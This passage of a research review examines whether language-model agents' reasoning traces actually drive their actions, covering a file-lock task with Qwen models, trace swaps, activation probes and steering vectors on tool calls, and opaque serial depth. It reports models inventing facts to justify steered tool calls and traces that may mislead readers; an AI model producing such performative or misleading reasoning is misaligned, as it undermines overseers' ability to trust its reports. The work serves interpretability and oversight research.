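Chen and colleagues suggest three reasons why a model might write deep lookahead but not use it to choose a move. The network may be unable to carry values back through a long text. It may have learned shortcuts, such as responding to obvious threats. Ignoring distant predictions may also lead to better moves, because simulation errors build up with each step. In the invented example, if the model often lost track of the pieces after one reply, the score of −4 would be weak grounds for giving up move A.

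Even accurate predictions may not improve an agent's performance. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models an exact copy of their environment, where they could test actions before taking them. The tasks included navigation, robot manipulation and the box-pushing game Sokoban. Average success rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, stayed the same for one model and fell for the other six. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy in almost every task, yet its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Agents did even worse when the researchers required them to simulate actions first.

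These agents had accurate predictions but still used them badly, often planning repeatedly without making progress. However, they had no special training with the simulator, so they may not have learned when to trust it. The results also varied by task. On FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling through the ice, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% with access to the simulator.

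## Reasoning that works out the current state before acting

Mouseli and Moayedi built a task in which an agent must work out from a list of past events what is true now, such as whether a file is locked. Their results are the strongest evidence so far that an agent's next action can depend on the reasoning in its trace. This reasoning is state tracking rather than forward simulation, because the task never requires the agent to predict what would follow a move.

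### The file-lock task

The agent manages three log files and a report, and issues one command per turn for up to eight turns. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, leave locked files alone and make sure the report ends up locked. The first observation shows whether each file is locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches one randomly chosen file between locked and unlocked. The next observation names the file but not its new setting. The agent can check a file, but this uses a turn.

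In an invented history, the opening list shows alpha.log as unlocked and beta.log as locked. The job first toggles alpha.log, locking it. Two commands later it toggles beta.log, unlocking it. It then toggles alpha.log again, so the agent may move both files. An agent that relied on the opening list would have tried to move alpha.log while it was locked and would have left beta.log behind. Unlike the grid-world prompt, which displayed the current map, this prompt doesn't state whether a file is locked after a toggle unless the agent checks, though it contains all the evidence needed to work that out.

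An attempt to move or delete a locked file counts as a violation. The violation rate, V, is the share of attempted moves and deletions that are violations.

### Generating reasoning and keeping it

Reasoning could help because the model works something out just before it acts, or because its earlier traces stay in the prompt as notes. The standard chat format for these Qwen models deletes old traces but keeps the replies that followed them. Mouseli and Moayedi varied both things separately:

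effect of generating = V(no reasoning) − V(reasoning, old text deleted)

effect of retaining = V(reasoning, old text deleted) − V(reasoning, old text kept)

The agent's past commands and observations stayed in the prompt throughout. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, including those for a longer version with sixteen turns and seven toggles.

| Agent | Violations, 8 turns | Tasks completed, 8 turns | Violations, 16 turns | Tasks completed, 16 turns |
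|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 44% | 28.5% | 40% |
| Reasons, keeps only past commands | 1.9% | 76% | 4.6% | 67% |
| Reasons, also keeps past replies | 2.3% | 74% | 4.8% | 67% |
| Reasons, keeps replies and traces | 1.4% | 76% | 1.7% | 75% |

In the eight-turn version, generating reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points. Retaining it lowered the rate by another 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The agents that reasoned also completed more tasks, so they did not avoid violations by doing nothing. These results are not comparable with the rates of 49% and 6% given earlier for this model, which came from single saved decisions, none from the first two turns. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar pattern. Its violation rate was 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it.

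Keeping old traces mattered more in the sixteen-turn version, where it cut the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also seems to reduce how much new reasoning the model writes. In the eight-turn version, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn without its old traces and about 3,600 with them.

An agent that does not reason can use old traces too. When the prompt of an agent that answered directly included earlier replies and traces, violations per 100 decisions fell from 5.25 to 1.25 for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. The second drop overstates the improvement, because Qwen3.5-9B attempted less than a third as many moves and made fewer safe ones.

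### Notes that go out of date

An agent's note about a file helps only while it is true. The researchers took 150 points per model where the agent's last note about a file was correct, such as "beta.log is unlocked", and compared the agent's next command with and without an announcement that the job had just toggled that file. Update sensitivity measures how much the announcement changes the share of cases in which the agent moves the file. It is positive when the change is in the right direction and zero when there is no net response.

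In 75 cases, half of the total, the toggle locked a file that the note described as unlocked. With the notes in its prompt but no new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 36 of these cases without the toggle and in 31 with it. With new reasoning, it moved the file in 52 cases without the toggle and in 21 with it. Across both kinds of toggle, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's update sensitivity from 0.07 to 0.33 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 0.11 to 0.31. When Qwen3-8B didn't reason, the outdated notes made it perform worse. It moved the newly locked file in 31 cases with the notes, but in only 10 with the notes deleted.

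In each of the 21 remaining mistakes, the agent's action matched its trace. The model concluded that the file was unlocked, and the agent moved it. The job had also toggled the same file earlier in each history, and in eleven traces the model wrote that the file had been toggled "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. It seems to have confused the new event with the old one. When the researchers labelled each event with its place in the sequence, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh run. The labels made no clear difference to the agent that didn't reason, which suggests that they helped by improving the reasoning.

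### Deleting old reasoning in longer tasks

The lock task is small, and its prompt always contains the full history. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of keeping old reasoning in the prompt on longer tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. The agent, based on DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoned at every step, but the software deleted the trace from the prompt after the agent acted and received the result. On 80 tasks, deleting all old reasoning raised the average score from 62.7 to 71.8 out of 100 and cut tokens processed by 63%.

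The size of the improvement is doubtful. Deleting a random 5% of the reasoning tokens raised the score by about five points and more than halved the tokens processed. Wang and colleagues attribute such jumps to the fact that a small edit can change every later action, but ordinary variation between runs could also produce them. The only method they tested on all 260 tasks was a selective one that deletes the most predictable parts of each trace. It raised the score by 11 points on the 80 tasks but by only two on the full set, where the score rose sharply in security and fell in the other three areas. The results suggest that an agent can often manage without its old traces, but not that deleting them usually improves its performance.

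In other tests, deleting reasoning lowered the agent's score when the reasoning held conclusions that it had not yet written anywhere else. The researchers restarted an agent at such a point, midway through an office task. It scored 0.872 out of 1 with all its reasoning or with only the latest trace, and 0.760 without the latest trace. Deleting all the reasoning lowered the score to 0.815 in one comparison and 0.675 in another. Once the agent had written the relevant code to disk, deleting its reasoning left the score unchanged, although the agent then wrote two and a half times as much new reasoning.

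This fits the lock task, where the history records every event and the agent can work out the locks again from it. Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that old reasoning may matter more if the software deletes or summarises earlier observations. The agent may then lose the evidence for a conclusion, and its old trace may be the only record.

### Dots, borrowed reasoning and a correct table

If reasoning helps at the moment of action, the benefit might come from its content or just from the extra text. To test which, the researchers changed what came immediately before the command in 400 saved decisions per model. The table shows how many attempted moves and deletions were violations.

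| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| As many dots as the trace has tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots had almost no effect. Reasoning from another episode didn't help either model, though it was fluent and about the same kind of task; it described different locks. These results count against the padding reading, under which neutral filler should help as much as the trace.

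The accurate table gave the most surprising result of the controls. If the trace only supplied the current state, the table should have worked just as well. It lowered the violation rate, but it also made the agents act more. Qwen3-8B issued 148 move commands instead of 79 and checked a file 18 times instead of 155, so its total violations rose from 21 to 32.

### Acting on someone else's reasoning

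The researchers then made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the opening list gave one log file as locked or unlocked. The model reasoned about each prompt separately, and the researchers swapped the two traces.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file, and it moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs. In the other pairs, it did something else first, such as checking a different file. When the trace from the unlocked copy replaced its own trace in the locked copy, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the trace fixed affected this decision in at most two pairs. After the same swap, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs. In these cases, both agents acted on the trace from the other copy even though their own prompts contradicted it.

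The borrowed trace may only have overridden a decision already made, but a harder version of the test addresses this possibility. In 122 pairs, the job toggled the file's lock once, so its current state was the opposite of the one in the opening list.

| Text before the command (Qwen3-8B) | Moves the file when it is locked | Moves the file when it is unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 17 | 4 |
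| Own reasoning | 4 | 37 |
| Reasoning from the other copy | 39 | 4 |

Without reasoning, the agent tended to follow the outdated list and got the answer backwards. It tended to get the answer right when it used its own reasoning. If the model had already chosen its command before the trace began, deleting the trace should have left the command much the same.

Qwen3.5-9B did not show the same effect on these harder pairs. Reasoning cut its moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 out of 303, but it moved the unlocked file about as rarely with reasoning (12) as without it (13). The swap changed little. Reasoning made the model more careful, but there is no sign that the trace led it to act on the correct lock.

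In another edit, the researchers changed only the explicit statements about a file's lock, turning "locked" into "unlocked" or the reverse, and left the rest of the finished trace as it was. In all but one pair, this made no difference to whether the agent moved the file. After one such edit, a trace by Qwen3.5-9B described alpha.log as "unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent left the file alone. The command seems to depend more on the trace's conclusion about what to do than on the facts listed before it. Chen and colleagues found something similar in four-in-a-row, where models kept their moves as long as the paragraphs about the move remained. In both experiments, the deleted or altered text may still have shaped the conclusion.

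### Knowing the lock and obeying it

Asking the models directly whether each file is locked tests whether they already know the current locks and only write them out when reasoning. When a file had not been toggled since the prompt last gave its lock state, Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.99 even without reasoning. When an odd number of toggles had made that information outdated, the AUROC fell to 0.28, which is worse than guessing because the model favoured the old value. Its own reasoning raised this to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B's AUROC in the outdated cases was 0.56 with or without reasoning.

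Probes of Qwen3-8B's activations did little better, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69 on outdated values. Over all cases, they were about as accurate as a classifier that used only word frequencies in the prompt. A stronger probe might find more, but these results give no evidence that the model had worked out the new lock before it started to write.

In the eight-turn runs without reasoning, however, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files involved a file that the prompt had last explicitly described as locked, with no toggle since. Failing to keep track of toggles therefore did not cause most of the violations. The model moved these files even though it answers questions about such files almost perfectly. Reasoning nearly eliminated these mistakes as well, cutting the violation rate for files whose locks had never changed from 12.8% to 0.4% or less.

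This doesn't match the state-tracking reading, which led us to expect errors made without a trace to occur mostly where the state had changed. Mouseli and Moayedi conclude that reasoning in this task both updates the state, as the toggle tests show, and connects the state to the commands the rules allow. This second role would also explain why an accurate table was not enough.

The model may also use different information to answer a question than to choose a command. The researchers ran a prompt in which a file was unlocked, but copied in some of the activations from a matching prompt in which it was locked. In Qwen3-8B's middle layers, copying the activations from the part of the history that didn't state the lock reproduced up to 57% of the difference between the two prompts in the log-probability of the move command, but no more than 19% of the difference in the model's answer about the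 lock. A correct answer about the state is therefore a poor predictor of what the agent will do.

### Why writing adds computation

One general reason written reasoning can help is that it lets a transformer carry out longer chains of dependent steps. The model produces each token by passing activations through a fixed number of layers. A step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. A longer prompt allows more steps in parallel, but not a longer chain. Once the model writes a token, the next pass takes it as input to the first layer and can build on it. With L layers, writing n tokens increases the longest possible chain from about L layers to about n × L.

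In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can perform without readable intermediate steps. A computation that needs more sequential steps than this has to pass through the written text. They calculate upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and provide a method for calculating them for any neural network.

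The argument also shows a limit of the dots control. Using as many dots as the trace has tokens gives the model the same number of extra positions at which to compute, but the dots are the same whatever the model has worked out, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer. The model therefore can't carry out as long a chain of dependent steps as it could with a written trace.

Serial depth is probably not the main reason Qwen3-8B needs its trace in the lock task. The eight-turn version has only three toggles, and combining them takes far fewer steps than the model's 36 layers could perform in principle. Avoiding many of the violations required no updating. Limited serial depth makes some tasks impossible without written reasoning, but an agent may also depend on its trace for a task that a better-trained network of the same depth could do without one.

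### Text as stored state

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues propose treating a trace as stored state, the information a process needs to continue, rather than as an explanation. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. The person can add one word before each reset and must then continue from the board alone. The words have to be useful to that person, but nobody else needs to understand them.

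In one of their examples, the person has to find the ninth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The board reads 11, 11, 12, 13, 15, 18, 23, 31, 44. The person adds 10 to every number before writing it down, subtracts 10 before each calculation, and correctly answers 34. An observer would think the working was wrong, although the answer depends on it. Even with the true numbers, the board would show only the results, not the arithmetic behind them.

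A trace can therefore be necessary to an action and still mislead a reader. The swap test doesn't rule this out in the lock task, because moving a trace written in a private code to the other prompt would move the code too. The 21 mistakes are better evidence that the words have roughly their ordinary meaning, since each trace included a plain English statement that the file was unlocked and the agent then moved it. But the edited traces show that a plain statement such as "alpha.log: unlocked" need not affect the action as a reader would expect. Levy and colleagues offer a way of thinking about traces but don't measure how often models use such codes.

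### What models can do without writing

How much an agent needs its trace also depends on how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, December 2025) tested this with easy maths problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, meaning that it solved half of the problems that would take a person that long. The time horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. Later models can do more. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Astra often answers questions that require several linked facts and that GPT-5.6 Sol usually gets wrong.

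Network depth has grown much more slowly than that, at least in models whose design is public. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that their version of the measure closely follows the number of layers in open-weight models and has increased slowly in recent years. By design, ordinary training after the initial phase doesn't change it. If commercial models have followed a similar course, much of the progress must come from better use of the available depth. We could then infer little from an upper limit on depth about how much of that depth a particular model has learned to use.

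The lock task may show the beginning of this change. Reasoning lowered the violation rate by about 20 percentage points in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but by only 11.5 points in the 14-billion-parameter model, mainly because the larger model made fewer mistakes without reasoning. Nobody has reported the same test on a frontier agent. Such an agent might work out the state of the locks before it writes anything, and its trace could then look just like Qwen3-8B's even though the agent didn't need the trace to work out that state.

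## Tool decisions that can be read before the reasoning starts

Before an agent picks a command, it has to choose whether to use a tool. In several open-weight models, researchers can predict this choice from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. If the model has already chosen by then, a trace that weighs up a tool call is performative, and an agent that reasons at length without acting may have decided not to act before it started reasoning. But those activations may also contain most of the facts the choice depends on, so the prediction may succeed even if the model hasn't chosen yet.

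### Predicting a call from the end of the prompt

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests that included a list of tools. Some requests came from When2Call, a benchmark in which the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that no tool fits. The researchers took the rest from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), combining simple requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that no listed tool can.

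Esakkiraja and colleagues let each model reason and respond, then labelled the run by whether the model called a tool. They trained linear probes on activations from nine points, starting just before the first reasoning token and ending just after the trace. Before any reasoning, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dropped about 5% of the way into the trace, then rose to nearly 1.0 by the end. The early prediction matched the final one in over 80% of runs, and the final prediction almost always matched what the model did. The researchers conclude that reasoning models can encode their choice of action before they start deliberating in text.

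In the remaining runs, up to a fifth of the total, the model may have changed its choice while reasoning, or the early probe may have been wrong. The early and late predictions agreed less often in GPT-OSS-20B, which the researchers tested separately. The dip near the start of the trace is also ambiguous. The model may have reopened the question, or its activations in the middle of a sentence may mostly concern the next few words, with the earlier information still available to it.

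### Pushing the choice with a vector

To test whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues built a steering vector from it. It is the difference between the average activation at the end of the prompt in runs with a tool call, μ₊, and in runs without one, μ₋:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Adding this vector to the activations pushes the model towards a tool call, and subtracting it pushes the model away. The researchers tried to induce calls on 100 new requests where the model had not called a tool, and to suppress them on 100 where it had. The table shows how often the strongest push reversed the model's choice. It has no figures for GLM-Z1-9B without thinking because the researchers could not switch that model's thinking off.

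| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed, thinking on | Calls suppressed, thinking off | Calls induced, thinking on | Calls induced, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 18% | 62% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | – | 21% | – |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | – | 79% | – |

(Another table in the paper gives 45 flips instead of 49.) As a control, the researchers added a vector from an unrelated task, judging whether statements are true. This vector reversed no choices in any model or benchmark, so disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction does not explain the flips.

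### Reasons for an imposed call

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model reasons that the tool can't play music and tells the user so. With the vector added, it again notes that the tool only adjusts the volume. It then writes "Wait, maybe they want to play the baby Shark song", concludes that setting the volume must be the right action, and sets it to 100.

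Esakkiraja and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges to compare each steered response with the original and assign the change to one of six categories. Among Qwen3-4B's responses on When2Call where steering induced a tool call, the judges agreed on the category for 58. In 53 of these, the judges found that the model had invented a fact, a default value or a user intention to support the call. In the other five, the model acknowledged an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds, as in the "Baby Shark" case.

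When steering suppressed a tool call instead, the most common change in Qwen3-4B on When2Call was longer and more hesitant reasoning. In one example, a user asks for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and a suitable search tool is available. The unsteered model calls it after a few sentences. The steered model writes nearly three times as much, including a concern that the tool might need a state as well as a city, and ends with a request for more details.

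The invented support is weaker evidence of after-the-fact justification than it appears. The researchers induced calls only on requests where the model had originally not called a tool, often because information was missing or no tool fitted. A model that calls a tool anyway will usually have to invent a value or a purpose for it. The judges also knew which response the researchers had steered, and in which direction. It would be useful to compare these traces with those of unsteered models that call the wrong tool by mistake, which may contain just as many inventions.

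The order of events is also uncertain. The vector may have fixed the choice before the model found reasons for it, as the justification reading holds, or it may have made a weak reason seem convincing, which then led to the call. In one example where steering failed, Qwen3-4B wrote that it needed a weather tool, although the user had asked for an application's name and version and the list contained no weather tool. It then went through the listed tools one by one and correctly declined to call any. The reasoning may have corrected an error caused by the steering, or the steering may have been too weak to change the decision.

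### What the probe may have read

A probe that predicts tool calls may be detecting facts about the request that make a call likely, such as whether one of the listed tools fits, rather than a choice the model has made. A text-only baseline, such as the word-frequency classifier in the file-lock study, helps to distinguish these possibilities, because only the probe's advantage over the baseline is evidence of something the model has computed.

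Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such baseline, but one is important for their data. In the BFCL set, the requests that need a call and those that don't come from different collections, which may differ in style. Some When2Call prompts list no tools at all. A classifier could probably predict many of the choices from these clues alone.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) built pairs of coding prompts that differed in a single verb. With "write", Qwen3-8B called a tool that writes files, and with "discuss" it replied in text. A probe could tell the two kinds of request apart by layer 1 of the network's 36 layers. But the state that controlled the call took shape mainly in layers 20 to 23, so a probe at layer 1 would have predicted the choice very well before the network had computed it.

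The probes in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment worked best in the middle and later layers, so they probably used more than single words. However, a network also needs several layers to work out whether a tool suits a request, and an agent can have that information without having decided what to do.

### A push at a single token

Esakkiraja and colleagues built their steering vector from activations at the end of the prompt, but they added it both while the model read the prompt and throughout its response. A flipped decision therefore doesn't show that the state before the trace determined the action, because the vector may have changed the reasoning sentence by sentence.

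Comparing results with thinking on and off also suggests that the trace contributes to the effect. The strongest push induced calls on 62% of When2Call requests with Qwen3-4B's thinking on and 29% with it off. If the choice were fixed before the trace and the trace did nothing, the two rates should be similar. The trace may contribute because each altered sentence influences the next. However, the calls induced with thinking off did not depend on a trace.

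Gong and colleagues intervened more precisely. They ran Qwen3-8B with thinking off, so that the first token of its response showed whether it was calling a tool. They averaged the difference in activations between "write" and "discuss" prompts at layer 24 on the last prompt token, then added or subtracted the resulting vector only there. On 200 new pairs, adding it raised the tool-call rate on "discuss" prompts from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the rate on "write" prompts from 100% to 0%.

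The same vector had weaker effects in long customer-service conversations with many tools. Adding it caused a tool call on 70% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it prevented 37% of calls. A random vector of the same size changed 0% and 1.5% of these choices, respectively. But in another control, a random vector led to calls on 18.7% of the prompts that asked for discussion. Random vectors can therefore change tool decisions too, so testing only one unrelated vector, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did, is a weak control.

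Gong and colleagues also traced where the choice came from. The prompt's instructions on how to format a tool call gave the model a strong tendency to make one. The average probability of a call was 85% with a neutral verb such as "handle" and below 1% with verbs such as "discuss". Without the formatting instructions, it was close to zero with either kind of verb. Verbs such as "discuss" activated features that counteracted the tendency, and when they switched off five of these features, the share of such prompts that led to a call rose from 3% to 25.5%.

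The verb's effect also depended on the tool. When asked to "review" code, the model made a call 4% of the time if its tool wrote files and 100% of the time if its tool submitted reviews. The model was responding to the match between request and tool, so an agent that fails to act may have received a request that doesn't seem to match its tools.

These experiments show that a state at the end of the prompt can control whether a model calls a tool when it has to act immediately. They can't show whether that state would still control the action after several hundred words of reasoning. To test this, researchers could add the steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, then let the model reason without further steering. If its action still flipped, they could also replace the trace with one from an unsteered run to see whether the effect had passed through the text.

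### Needing a tool and choosing to call one

A model may have information about whether it needs a tool without using that information to decide whether to call one. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark called When2Tool. The benchmark's tasks range from those most models can do unaided, such as adding two small numbers, to those almost impossible without a tool, such as looking up the year of a fictional event. The researchers had six Qwen and Llama models attempt every task without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed.

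A linear probe on activations at the end of the prompt predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. It also worked within each difficulty level, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96, so it did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

The label records whether the model would fail without a tool, not whether it calls one, and the two often differed. On 750 easy tasks, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls, and even the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864. The models made these calls even though their activations contained the information that a call was unnecessary. Similarly, in the file-lock task, an agent could correctly report that a file was locked and still try to move it.

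The models made poor use of this information in their written reasoning. When Sun and colleagues told them to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, and to use tools sparingly, the models skipped some unnecessary calls but also many necessary ones. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points on easy tasks and 34.7 on hard ones for each call it cut per task. Sun and colleagues conclude that such reasoning is largely superficial, because the probe predicted the need for a tool more accurately than the models' written reasoning did.

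That comparison favours the probe, which had learned from 900 examples of the model's own successes and failures, while the model had no such record when it reasoned. The probe may have learned, for instance, that this model fails at multiplication with very long numbers. The activations would then encode the length of the numbers, but the model might have no information that it fails on them, so "know" would be a strong word for what the probe detected. However, fine-tuning the models on 900 or 6,000 examples did not consistently reduce their tool calls, so a lack of examples may not be the whole explanation.

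Sun and colleagues then turned the probe's result into a sentence, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and had the model continue its response from there. Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A single sentence could therefore change the action, at least in the Qwen models. The Llama models partly ignored the sentence and followed the probe reliably only when the researchers forced the response to begin in the format of an answer or a tool call.

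### Calls announced but never made

The instruction to reason first had a much worse effect on the Llama models. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. The number of tool calls dropped to almost zero, as the models wrote that they were going to call a tool without producing a valid call.

In a log, this would look just like the behaviour that inspired the simulation reading, but trouble with the format is a more likely cause, as it may have been for o1 without native function calling. These Llama models have no separate scratchpad, so they reason in the ordinary reply, and a model that has started a reply in prose may fail to switch to the structured format of a tool call. Consistent with this explanation, the Llama models did better when the researchers forced the format. So if a model announces a call but doesn't make it, that is poor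 evidence that the trace was insincere or that the model had secretly chosen not to act.

### Choices that take shape during the reasoning

In other experiments, the choice can't be read at the end of the prompt and only becomes clear as the model reasons. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a conversation among several people and choose whether to speak or stay silent. The task involves no tools, but the model still has to decide whether to act. The study also includes the text-only baseline that the tool-calling probes lacked.

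| What the classifier used | AUROC for the choice to speak |
|---|---|
| Words of the prompt only | 0.631 |
| Activations before reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the trace | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the trace | 0.976 |

Before reasoning began, the probe did little better than the word-based classifier, and it did not improve until the last quarter of the trace. Its low scores up to that point are evidence against an early choice. The jump at the end is less informative, because by then the model may have written its conclusion, and a probe can pick that up from the text.

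The low figures could also come from a weak probe, but a further test makes that unlikely. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to give its choice without reasoning. The probe then predicted the choice from the end of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the words alone, so the method can evidently detect an early choice when there is one.

The activations before reasoning did contain information about what kind of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. A probe identified the kind with 51% accuracy before reasoning and 34% at the end, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five kinds. The model seems to have represented the situation before reasoning and decided what to do later. A study that probes for tool calls without a text-only baseline could easily mistake a representation of the situation for a decision about what to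 do.

Mendi and Bent also edited the traces. With thinking off, the original model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Cutting a trace short changed many choices, but neutral filler of the same length changed even more, so much of the effect came from disrupting the model's usual reasoning. The trace's content had a modest but statistically reliable effect, since keeping the first half of the real trace brought the choices closer to those made with the full trace.

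The result varies with the input. The main tests used short, three-line contexts. With full conversations, the activations before reasoning held a modest signal beyond the words of the prompt, but it was much weaker than the signal after reasoning.

Tool calls can follow the same pattern. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, trained detectors for two mistakes: calling a tool when none of the listed tools applies, and failing to call a tool that the task requires. They measured the detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector ranks real mistakes above other cases. A detector that guesses at random scores about the share of mistakes in the data.

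With Qwen3-4B's thinking on, the detector for unnecessary calls had an average precision of 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the trace. Unnecessary calls are rare when this model thinks, which partly explains the low precision at the prompt but not the rise. With thinking off, unnecessary calls could be predicted from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.994. The model seems to decide whether to make a call by the end of the prompt when thinking is off, and during the trace when it is on.

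This finding appears to conflict with the AUROC above 0.90 that Esakkiraja and colleagues found for the same model with thinking on. The choice of requests may explain the difference. Ke and colleagues' test of unnecessary calls includes only requests that no listed tool can handle, so detecting whether a tool fits would not improve their detector's score. Esakkiraja and colleagues mixed requests with and without a suitable tool, and a probe that detected whether there was one would have scored well. Much of their early signal may therefore reflect whether the request had a suitable tool.

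Missed calls were easier to predict early. Across the Qwen3 models with thinking on, average precision was 0.81 to 0.93 at the end of the prompt and rose by only 0.07 to 0.18 during the trace. This suggests that when agents reason without acting, their inaction can often be predicted before they write anything. However, the detector may be responding to features of the request that tend to cause the mistake, such as unusual wording, rather than to a choice the model had already made.

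Ke and colleagues also found that a detector could work well without identifying the neurons responsible for the mistakes. Randomly chosen groups of neurons detected mistakes almost as well as the selected ones, and altering the neurons the detector relied on most had no more effect than the controls. But altering neurons that contributed strongly to the network's computation did change how often the models called tools.

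### Acting first and explaining afterwards

One way to test whether a model needs its trace to choose an action is to make it act before writing one. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* with models that control vehicles and robots from camera images. In the main task, the model navigates a car through an underground car park by outputting instructions such as "turn right". The researchers scored it by F1, which accounts for both wrong and missed instructions.

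The model followed the reasoning trace even when the image contradicted it. When the model reasoned before acting, its F1 was 72.1%. F1 fell to 11.8% when the researchers replaced every trace with the same text, which described an exit on the right and ended with the decision to turn right. In another test, they kept the model's own description of the scene and reversed only the directions, such as "left" and "right", and F1 fell to 16.8%.

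Lin and colleagues argue that the second test rules out simple copying of words, because the model followed a conclusion within an otherwise accurate trace. But the traces included the decision explicitly, so a model that copied the direction from the trace would produce the same result. Like other swaps, these tests also don't show where the decision in the original trace came from. The effect was much smaller in a task where the model plotted a path to a target, with the replaced trace increasing the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

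Lin and colleagues trained another version of the model to give its instruction first and the explanation afterwards. Its F1 was 74.5%, compared with 73.5% for a version with no reasoning and 72.1% for the version that reasoned first. The researchers acknowledge that these versions differ in training as well as output order. A model trained on an equal mix of both orders avoids most of that problem because the same network can be run either way. It scored 74.0% when it acted first and 71.7% when it reasoned first.

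In this task, the model followed its trace when it had one, but chose at least as well without one. Reasoning first did help a weaker version with little training on driving, raising its F1 from 63.7% to 68.9%. All the tasks were short, and an instruction based on a single view of a road sign probably takes less reasoning than a plan with many steps.

Training models to write explanations also improved their performance when the explanations came after the action. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, a model trained without reasoning succeeded 62.0% of the time, one that reasoned first 67.1%, and one that acted first and explained afterwards 69.2%. Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to training, where learning to write the explanations also improves how the network processes images. In the driving data, the explanations had the same wording in both orders, so a reader who saw only the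 explanation could not tell whether the model wrote it before or after choosing.

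## Reasoning text that does no work

The driving model chose its instruction about as well before writing an explanation as after, so it did not need the explanation. On the padding reading, much of the text in agents' traces is unnecessary in general. Researchers can test this by deleting text and letting the agent continue. Choosing what to delete is hard, because deleting a whole trace removes useful and useless sentences together.

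### Four kinds of waste

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, had a judge model choose the text. They recorded complete runs of agents on coding, customer service and general tool-use tasks, and read some of them to see what kinds of waste kept coming up. They settled on four:

- Restated text repeats something already in the prompt, such as a policy or a tool result.
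- A duplicate fetch calls a tool again for information that has not changed.
- Padding, in their narrower sense, is wording without content, such as a sign-off or the announcement of an action just before the action.
- A detour is exploration that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary.

They count the first three as strict waste. Detours are separate because an agent often can't tell in advance which path will fail.

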